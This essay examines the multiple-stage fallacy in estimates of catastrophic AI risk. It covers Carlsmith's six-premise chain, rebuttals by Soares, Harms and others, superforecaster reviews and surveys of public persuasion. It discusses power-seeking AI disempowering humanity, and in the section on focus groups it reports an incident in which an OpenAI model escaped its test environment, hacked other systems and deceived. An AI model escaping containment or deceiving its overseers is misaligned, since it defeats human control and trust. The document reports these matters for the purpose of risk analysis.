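Most of the gap between the two men's estimates has the same source. Soares still got 69 per cent when he used all six of Carlsmith's steps, because he was much more confident than Carlsmith that AI would arrive in time, that it would be hard to make safe and that the failure would be total.

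### Errors in the other direction

A list of pathways to a disaster can make the risk look too large. If six independent pathways each have a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring is 5.9 per cent. Somebody reluctant to give figures near zero might put each at 10 per cent, which raises the total to 47 per cent. Kaufman described a similar inconsistency, in which somebody gives a 50 per cent chance of war, and also 50 per cent each for war with Russia and war with China. Unless those two wars would always happen together, the last two figures imply a chance of war above 50 per cent.

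Soares used the same logic against Carlsmith's "we'll be fine" version. We are safe if any one step fails, so giving each of the six steps a probability of about 50% puts the probability of safety near 63 in 64. Soares therefore thought this version still had the bias that came from multiplying.

Soares offered a chain for survival instead, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put the chance of survival at 22.5 per cent. Soares did not endorse the numbers. He wanted people to explain how a chain for catastrophe and a chain for survival could both seem reasonable yet give such different answers. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions were met. A survival chain that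 omits such routes understates the chance of survival, and a catastrophe chain can understate the chance of catastrophe in the same way.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, objected to its focus on how a catastrophe might happen. He compared the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position they are confident they can win from. For AI, this would be a world in which nobody is likely to release a system that disempowers humanity. He thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, so they give too little weight to how many people might build one. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 per cent.

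Carlsmith replied that a good future in the broad sense depends on many things his report did not cover, such as whether people misuse safe systems. But he accepted that he could have emphasised the need for a stable position more. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiplied to 30 per cent, so the method he criticised can still produce a high number.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the five exits

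The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent this and gave a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones had not worked.

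| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such systems | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, on the grounds that the figures were conditional. The review argued that Silver's stages were different, since a candidate who had passed three would very probably pass the rest. Someone who gave each of the five steps to catastrophe a probability of 50 per cent would also get a low total, about 3 per cent. But this is the drift that Soares had described, so it doesn't show that a low total is right.

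Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors Yudkowsky had described. His most specific complaint was that the second and third exits overlap, because some of the reasons for expecting better methods to work, such as training the system in many different settings, were also reasons for expecting ordinary training to work. The third exit applies only if ordinary training has already failed, so those reasons can't be counted again. If the better methods would fail whenever ordinary training did, the third exit would not lower the risk, and the total would be 8.6 per cent instead of 2.6.

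Harms also objected to giving each step a moderate figure merely because the subject is uncertain. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, a person might think 99 per cent sounds reasonable for any one year, but that implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over the century. This example counts against Harms's own side, because here the method exaggerates the danger. It shows that a person can get a high or low estimate of the risk by choosing whether to split survival or catastrophe into steps.

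Harms pointed out that the six stages leave out some routes to disaster. People might use an obedient system to commit an atrocity, or AI might gradually push humans aside without a war. The review had put the chance of disaster from other uses of AI at about 8 per cent, separately from the 2.6 per cent, so the two writers were partly measuring different outcomes.

Harms then used a chain himself. He wrote that for a near miss to save humanity, an AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80 per cent each, these five conditions give 33 per cent, and he thought the blogger's 60 per cent was far too high. His argument may be correct, but it is open to the same questions about correlation and missing routes. For example, people who had united to defeat a dangerous system would probably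 find it easier to agree on a ban.

Harms suggested replacing the five exits with two questions: whether anyone will build superintelligence, and whether things will go well if they do. This would prevent the double counting, but almost everything the two writers disagree about falls under the second question.

### Readers who never multiply

The multiple-stage fallacy is a criticism of people who multiply the probabilities of steps, so it gives no reason to expect that members of the public will become less worried after reading a chain. A reader who judges the whole story directly is more likely to give it a higher probability than its steps imply, an error called conjunctive overestimation.

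The same reluctance to go near 100 per cent can make an overall estimate too low or too high, depending on how the steps are combined. Suppose that each of six steps really has a conditional probability of 90 per cent, so that the whole chain has a probability of 53 per cent, but a reader estimates 75 per cent for each step. If a researcher multiplies her answers, the result is 18 per cent, which is much too low. If she forms her own overall impression by averaging them, she gets 75 per cent, which is much too high.

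An author's mistakes in multiplying can still mislead a reader who accepts the total. Silver's readers saw "2 per cent" and did not have to multiply anything. Morris reports that Silver came to see using percentages as a serious lapse, because they made his guesses look more precise than they were. A reader who trusts an AI estimate's author could likewise adopt a total that is too low, even if the steps alone would have alarmed her.

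An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to read either a three-step or a six-step version of the same argument. If people avoid high figures, the product of their ratings should be lower in the six-step group. The fallacy does not imply any particular change in their direct estimates of the overall probability, which could stay the same or rise.

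## Superforecasters and the six premises on power-seeking AI

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report. Each gave a probability for all or most of his six premises, assuming that the earlier ones had come true, and an overall probability of existential catastrophe. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the project. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, funded it through a $231,000 contract.

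The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their own forecasts there. The final round closed in May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 | Product of May medians so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems become possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 80% |
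| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | |

The forecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, for which their May medians multiply to 42 per cent, against his 21 per cent. They were less worried than he was about what happens once dangerous systems are in use, especially at step 5.

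One of the report's earlier reviewers, Aschenbrenner (2021), similarly expected serious accidents but also expected people to contain them. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argued that states and companies with bad aims already hold one another in check, and that a rogue AI system would face many rivals, including narrower AI systems built for defence. He added that governments could cut off its supply of computer chips. Carlsmith replied that the rivals might keep one another in check without helping us, just as humans compete with each other and no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little power. Aschenbrenner gave step 4 a probability of 65 per cent, the same as Carlsmith, but gave step 5 only 20 per cent.

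He also gave step 6 just 50 per cent, because he thought the systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a clear figure for this step in 2022, nine put it at 95 per cent or more and seven at 20 per cent or less. Carlsmith considered step 6 largely a question of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

### Why the medians don't multiply

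The May medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but the median overall probability was 1 per cent, nearly five times as high. The medians of several steps need not multiply to the median of the totals, even if every forecaster is consistent, so this gap does not show that the forecasters' direct estimates were higher than their steps implied.

Suppose three people estimate the probability of each step in a two-step chain, and we multiply each person's estimates to get their overall probability. The first gives 10 and 10 per cent, for an overall probability of 1 per cent. The second gives 80 and 20, and the third gives 20 and 80, so each has an overall probability of 16 per cent. The median for each step is 20 per cent, and multiplying the two medians gives 4 per cent. The median overall probability is 16 per cent, so the two figures can differ even when nobody has made a mistake.

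The product of the step medians can also be higher than the median overall estimate. In September 2022, the step medians multiplied to 0.9 per cent, while the median overall estimate was 0.3 per cent. Many of the forecasters found one step very unlikely, but they disagreed about which. One gave step 1 a probability of 5 per cent, another gave step 3 a probability of 5 per cent, and a third gave step 4 a probability of 0.001 per cent. Each of these answers lowered that forecaster's overall estimate but barely changed the median for the step.

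Between the two rounds, the product of the median step probabilities fell from 0.9 to 0.2 per cent, while the median overall probability rose from 0.3 to 1 per cent. The group therefore appears less worried by the first measure but more worried by the second. Because new people had joined, neither change shows how discussion affected the original 21.

### Comparing each forecaster's two figures

The individual answers from September 2022 are public, which allows a better test. Eighteen of the 21 forecasters gave a number for every step and a single number overall. For 13 of them (AI experts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and non-experts 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11), the overall figure is close to the product of the steps, allowing for rounding. For example, AI expert 3's steps multiply to 7.8 per cent, and the overall figure is 7.7 per cent. The other five are listed below.

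| Forecaster | Steps 1 to 6 (%) | Multiplied estimate | Stated overall | Stated figure divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| AI expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| AI expert 10 | 91.5, 89, 49, 0.054, 29, 78 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

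Four of the five gave a higher overall probability than their steps imply. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict a difference in this direction if the product of the steps is too low and the forecaster's overall judgment corrects it. Conjunctive overestimation would also produce this difference, but in that case the overall judgment would be too high.

The two largest gaps may simply have arisen because Experts 4 and 9 forgot to assume the earlier steps and instead judged how likely each event was to happen at all. Expert 4's last three figures were 7, 5 and 6 per cent, with a stated total of 5. Expert 9's were 40, 15 and 10 per cent, with a stated total of 15. If so, the final figures, 6 and 10 per cent, are already estimates of the whole catastrophe, and they are not far from the stated totals. Expert 4's answers would still be slightly inconsistent, since a catastrophe that requires the loss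 of human power can't be more likely than the loss itself, but a gap of one percentage point is much easier to believe than a factor of 700.

Other rows suggest that the questions confused people. Non-expert 10 gave 20 per cent for step 6 and "20% or around 0%" overall, but this person's steps multiply to 0.0002 per cent. Non-expert 8 left out step 3 and gave two alternative answers for step 6. Good Judgment's original data listed several of this person's answers as 0.01 per cent, but these were changed after Carlsmith read the written review and thought it supported different ones. Expert 10 answered every question twice, using two definitions of what it means for a system to understand the world strategically, and Carlsmith averaged each pair. The product of the averaged steps need not equal the averaged total, so some of the gap between them may come from the averaging.

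The gaps affect the mean much more than the median. Across the 18 forecasters, the median is 0.2 per cent for the products and 0.3 per cent for the stated figures. The mean rises from 1.6 per cent for the products to 2.6 per cent for the stated figures, and experts 4 and 9 account for nearly all of that rise.

Most of the 13 people whose overall probability closely matched the product of their steps had probably just multiplied the steps together. Expert 8's overall probability, for example, was 0.000002 per cent, which nobody arrives at by judging a story as a whole. If so, they gave no direct estimate, and the close matches don't show that people's direct estimates agree with their steps.

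The report's earlier reviewers, who included philosophers and AI researchers, show much the same pattern. Nine of them gave probabilities for all six steps and an overall probability, and for eight of them the overall figure is close to the product of the steps. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. He gave an overall probability of 65 per cent, while his steps multiply to 44 per cent. Across both groups, six of 27 people gave totals clearly different from their product, and five of those totals were higher. Six tosses of a fair coin give at least five heads about one time in nine, so the tendency to go higher could be luck.

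### Asking forecasters about the fallacy

Good Judgment's survey also described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Seventeen of the 21 forecasters agreed to make their reviews public.

The question is rightly limited to catastrophe in worlds where all six premises are true. This is important because it keeps forecasters from justifying a higher direct estimate by pointing to other routes. However, forecasters answer it after rating the steps, and its wording reveals the supposed direction of the error. Someone who has just worked out a product of 0.3 per cent can't easily recover the number they would have given before rating the steps. They may stay near 0.3 per cent because they have seen it, or go higher because the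 wording implies that it is probably too low.

In a cleaner test, half the forecasters would give a direct estimate before seeing any steps, and the questions would be worded carefully. The form that Aschenbrenner filled in, which was very similar to the superforecasters' survey, called for rough probabilities for loosely defined claims, and its stated aim was only to get a general sense of the reviewer's attitude. That is a sensible way to find out where people disagree, but it is less suitable for detecting a difference between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

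### Do doubts about one step go with doubts about another?

AronT, who thinks that people underestimate how closely the steps are connected, looked for evidence in the earlier reviewers' ratings. If a reviewer who gives one step a high probability also tends to give others high probabilities, some shared belief may influence all of those ratings. AronT converted each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before calculating the correlations. On this scale, 1 and 10 per cent are much further apart than 41 and 50 per cent, which suits ratings that range from 0.1 to 98 per cent.

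Among the nine reviewers who rated all six steps, the correlation is positive for ten of the 15 pairs of steps and negative for five. It is highest, at 0.93, between step 3 (safe systems are much harder to build) and step 5 (the damage grows until humanity loses power). Much of that comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the two steps probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent, but without him the correlation is still 0.79. The correlation between steps 2 and 4 is 0.66.

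AronT suggested reasons for both links. Someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps will think safety methods may stop working without warning and a system could seize power before anyone reacts. Someone who thinks society can't resist strong commercial incentives will expect companies to build these systems and then use them carelessly.

But a correlation between people is not evidence that any of them made a mistake. A reviewer who believes in sudden jumps might correctly give 80 per cent for both steps 3 and 5, and one who doesn't might correctly give 20 for both. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, though each person's multiplication would be sound. A person commits the fallacy when she assumes step 3 and doesn't raise her figure for step 5 enough. To detect it, a researcher would have to ask her about step 5 under different assumptions. AronT told readers to put almost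 no trust in the result, partly because the correlations are not independent.

The superforecasters' answers show little sign of the strongest link, between steps 3 and 5. The seven who put step 3 above 50 per cent gave a median of 15 per cent for step 5, and the nine who put step 3 below 50 per cent gave a median of 10 per cent.

### The same group without the six steps

The superforecasters also answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that did not use Carlsmith's chain. In May 2023 their median probability that AGI would exist by 2070 was 40 per cent. Assuming that it did, they gave a 6 per cent chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct, or have its future potential drastically reduced, because of losing control of AGI. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the stated total and 0.2 per cent for the product of the six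 medians.

The 2.4 can't be treated as what the forecasters believed before the steps affected their judgment, because the two questions cover different periods. Carlsmith's premises stop at 2070, 47 years after the forecast, while the other question runs for another 130 years. The other question also covers any loss of control, including one that did not involve a trillion-dollar disaster or a system that sought power. On the other hand, the 2.4 per cent leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070, to which the forecasters gave considerable weight, since they put its arrival by 2100 at 60 per cent. The 2.4 is also a product of two medians, so it has the same weakness as the 0.2.

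The technologies differ too. The same group gave an 80 per cent chance of Carlsmith's systems by 2070 and a 40 per cent chance of AGI. His systems need to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, so they could well come first, although Carlsmith wasn't sure that this justified such a large gap. Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. In a survey after a separate tournament, superforecasters gave a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 when it meant cheap systems that could fully replace human labour.

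The shorter question produced a higher figure, as one would expect if long chains lower estimates. But its later date and broader definition would raise the figure anyway, so the published medians aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

### How well have superforecasters predicted AI?

Carlsmith said the results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily, towards lower probabilities. He hadn't found most of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so different from those on which they had earned their reputation.

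Their later record on AI supports some of that caution. The separate tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI then made on four tests, compared with 24.6 per cent for the subject experts. The superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

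More recent forecasts have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving, within the year, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though some of the experts he consulted saw no special problem.

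The low total comes from steps 4 to 6, which concern how AI systems will behave, how people will respond and what would count as a catastrophe. Even if steps 1 to 3 were certain, the May medians would multiply to only 0.5 per cent, so underestimating the pace of AI does not by itself explain the low total. Mathematics tests do not measure what steps 4 to 6 describe. Somebody who underestimates what AI will be able to do may also underestimate how hard it would be to stop, but the tournament provides no evidence of such a link. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks.

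A forecaster's record is also weak evidence of how well they answer conditional questions. Nobody can score a probability for step 5 unless AI has first caused a trillion dollars of damage. Alexander notes that prediction markets have been slow to try such questions, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition never comes true.

### From forecasters to the public

The superforecasters are a poor group for testing whether conjunctive overestimation affects readers in general. Most of them seem to have multiplied the probabilities they gave each step, whereas someone reading a magazine article is more likely to form one impression of the whole story. The forecasters were also willing to write down extremely small numbers, and they had a detailed report to consider instead of a few paragraphs.

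They are also better at forecasting than the public. In the 2022 tournament, the educated members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute tested scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to dropping from the middle of a group to its bottom 3 per cent. But even the skilled forecasters did not find the conditional questions easy. If experts 4 and 9 did lose track of what they were supposed to assume, lay readers would probably do so more often, and multiplying their answers would give totals that were far too low.

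The project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chain changed anybody's mind. All 21 forecasters reviewed the same report, and none recorded an estimate beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that could fill this gap. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel, which puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. If some panellists saw the risk with its steps and others saw it without them, the results would show whether forecasters and the public respond to a chain in the same way.

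## Audiences who were shown arguments for AI catastrophe

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young listed arguments that AI threatens humanity, and wondered whether the public would find the same arguments weak. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls they ran to find out, which surveyed about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Grace called the project a small and scrappy poll, done without careful analysis.

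Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. They estimated the probability directly both times.

Before reading anything, participants gave an average probability of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. The question assumes that somebody builds the technology, which is roughly Carlsmith's first step. His 2021 probabilities for the other five steps multiply to about 8 per cent, so the median participant was already slightly more worried than he had been. The comparison is loose because his estimate concerns different systems and has a 2070 deadline.

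### A chain with three premises

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out each argument as a few numbered claims. The one they called "competent non-aligned agents" goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People won't work out how to give these systems goals that fit with human welfare and values.
3. Developers will build or select the systems to be highly capable, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
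4. AI will therefore control most of the future and steer it in ways that conflict with human welfare or values.

The first three claims are premises in a chain, and the fourth is its conclusion. The chain is shorter than Carlsmith's because it leaves out the incentives to build such systems and the early disaster that people fail to contain. It also includes no probabilities. Some other arguments on the list are barely chains. One consists of only two claims, that AI will have very large effects on society and that large effects generally bring a higher chance of large risks.

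In the main round, 65 per cent of people gave the same probability after reading, 20 per cent gave a higher one and 15 per cent a lower one. Among those who read a real argument, the average probability rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

That is weak evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate. In a sample of 500, about 100 people would have moved up and 75 down. If each of those 175 people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. But people who have just stated a number may want to stay close to it, as Hill's search planners perhaps did, and this would hide part of any real effect.

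### Adding counterarguments

Of the 40 participants in the first round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often said the argument was fairly compelling. This puzzled Grace and Young at first, but they now think the cause was a list of counterarguments printed below each argument, because estimates rose overall in the two later rounds, where they removed these lists.

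A split of 21 to 7 would come up by chance only about one time in 80, so the fall was probably real. Its cause is less certain, because Grace and Young compared two rounds and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. Some other difference between the rounds may have contributed.

For the three-step chain above, the list has three counterarguments:

- AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans.
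- Being more competent may not be enough to defeat every other form of power.
- The argument seems to apply equally well to companies, which people don't regard as an existential risk.

The first two counterarguments describe ways a premise could fail, while the point about companies challenges the reasoning. Support theory predicts that naming ways for a premise to fail will lower the estimate, and this small poll is the closest thing to a test of that prediction on AI risk. But the poll can't isolate the effect of naming them, because a counterargument also gives people a reason to doubt the premise. To separate the two effects, a pollster could tell one group only that a premise might be false and give another group reasons to think so.

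A reader of the post suggested printing a reply after each counterargument. If people were reacting to the mere presence of an objection, a reply might cancel that reaction and leave the effect of the argument itself.

### Music, experts and what people find compelling

One of the eleven texts was a control. It was introduced as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling.

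Perhaps people were just agreeing that AI will produce a lot of music. A text can be rated as compelling without making anyone think a catastrophe is more likely. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their own estimate from 26 per cent to zero. The average ratings for the eleven texts were also close together, all between 2 and 3.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which surprised Grace because people often use it in public. A reader suggested that this was because the text gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction. Somebody who had just answered 24 per cent would have to lower their estimate to agree with the experts. The wiki version of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the same 5 per cent figure.

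The three arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going wrong. In one, AI gives some people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic. In another, AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies. In the third, events move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, including the three-step chain, ranked next. This order would fit with many people finding it far-fetched that a machine would pursue power. But only about 45 people read each argument, and about 16 of them changed their answer, so another sample could easily produce a different order. The arguments also differ in both subject and structure, so their ranking can't show whether a series of steps raises or lowers estimates.

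Answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range, such as 5 to 25 per cent. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Button users changed their answers about as often as those who typed, even though a move from 8 to 20 per cent, for example, would not show up on the buttons. Button users also started with substantially lower estimates. Young suspected that buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable. A public survey linked to the 2022 forecasting tournament found a much larger effect of answer format.

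### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares audience members' beliefs before and after the event.

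About 180 people attended, and the analysis covers the 89 whose answers to both surveys could be matched. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely without outside interference. This assumption excludes some ways of avoiding the catastrophe, such as a ban or strict regulation. Someone who answered 50 per cent, but thought governments had an even chance of stepping in and preventing the disaster, would put the overall risk nearer 25 per cent.

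People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoint of each range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next.

| How much people had heard about the topic | Number | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
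|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates rose most, as one would expect if the talk gave them reasons they had never heard. The groups' estimates had been similar beforehand, so more room to rise does not explain the difference. The fall among experts is based on only two people. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone whom Soares had persuaded might have looked back and decided that she had known very little. This would make newcomers appear easier to persuade than they were.

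People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 0.80 points. Those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares took as a sign that people had really changed their minds. That may be right, but a good speaker can also make people more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

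The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median before it began was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' question did not include the assumption about outside interference, so the true difference may be smaller. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the average change would be too high. The surveys were anonymous, but some people may still have felt they ought to agree with the speaker after listening to him for an hour.

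The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk or none at all, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Because Kestin and Soares did not vary the argument's structure, the results can't show which part of the hour changed people's minds.

Counterarguments apparently lowered estimates in AI Impacts' first round, but they did not lower them here. This may be because Soares could answer each objection, which is close to what the reader of AI Impacts' post had proposed. The difference could also arise because the Harvard audience spent an hour on the subject and had come out of interest in it.

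### Headlines, articles and stories

Random assignment avoids several of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group saw five news headlines about existential risk from AI, each with an opening paragraph, while a control group saw no headlines. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits.

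The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, or be capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was only 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They also came to suspect that the question mixed up how probable a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. A headline has little room for a chain of premises, and mentioning the danger alone seems to raise concern a little. Anyone who claims that the steps of an argument raise concern therefore needs to show that they raise it more than a mention does.

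Longer texts have had mixed effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Results were inconclusive on the question closest to catastrophe, which was about fear of losing control of AI. That question used different statements before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

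The main part of the experiment tested wording. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI that described the systems either in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, or in plainer ones. The wording made little difference to their views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. If so, the reasons in a premise chain should affect readers more than the numbering of its steps, but the experiment did not compare the same reasons in different layouts.

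Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study comparing a story with more abstract arguments. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four texts: a summary of experts' warnings, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which humanity gradually loses control. Of the participants, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned. The story had the highest average score for increased concern (1.88) and the explanation of goals had the lowest (1.24).

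This order is consistent with the idea that a sequence of causes and effects makes an outcome feel more likely, as it did in the Poland forecast. However, differences that large would arise about 18 per cent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well. Wilson had no control group, and he asked people how much their concern had changed instead of measuring it before and after. He also did not ask for a probability, and somebody who learns that experts see a 5 per cent chance of extinction may become more concerned but still lower her own estimate.

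A real incident may be more persuasive than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from the heads of AI companies, which most conservatives did not find convincing. The second script replaced those warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants found the future dangers much more plausible with the second script.

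Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the incident may not fully explain the result. But the result fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that people change their minds more when they see a surprising event than when they imagine one. Readers of a premise chain usually have to imagine every step. If the first step resembles something that has already happened, they may find the later ones easier to believe.

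*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested how compelling people found different messages, rather than how likely they thought catastrophe was. 1,063 Americans saw sets of four short messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. People could have ranked the messages this way without thinking extinction improbable. A parent, for example, might put it at 20 per cent and still find a message about her child more likely to make her sign a petition.

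### Testing the steps themselves

None of these studies compared people shown an argument in steps with people shown the same argument without the steps. AI Impacts' figures can be used to estimate roughly how many people such an experiment would need. Suppose that people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, which is plausible when the mean is 24 and the median is 11. A researcher would then need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 1.3-point difference, the average rise in AI Impacts' main round, would take about 5,800 in each.

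The smaller of these experiments is quite feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone. Asking everyone for an estimate before and after reading would reduce the number of participants needed, because each person's second answer could be compared with their first. But it would also encourage people to repeat their first answer, as about two-thirds of those in AI Impacts' main round did.

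## Percentages or odds: how the answer format changes extinction estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. It also put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, most of whom, according to Williams, were from Britain and the United States. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

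The institute later asked the same group to give estimates as odds. It first listed ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table compares both sets of medians with those of the tournament's participants.

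| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Subject experts | 6% | 3% |

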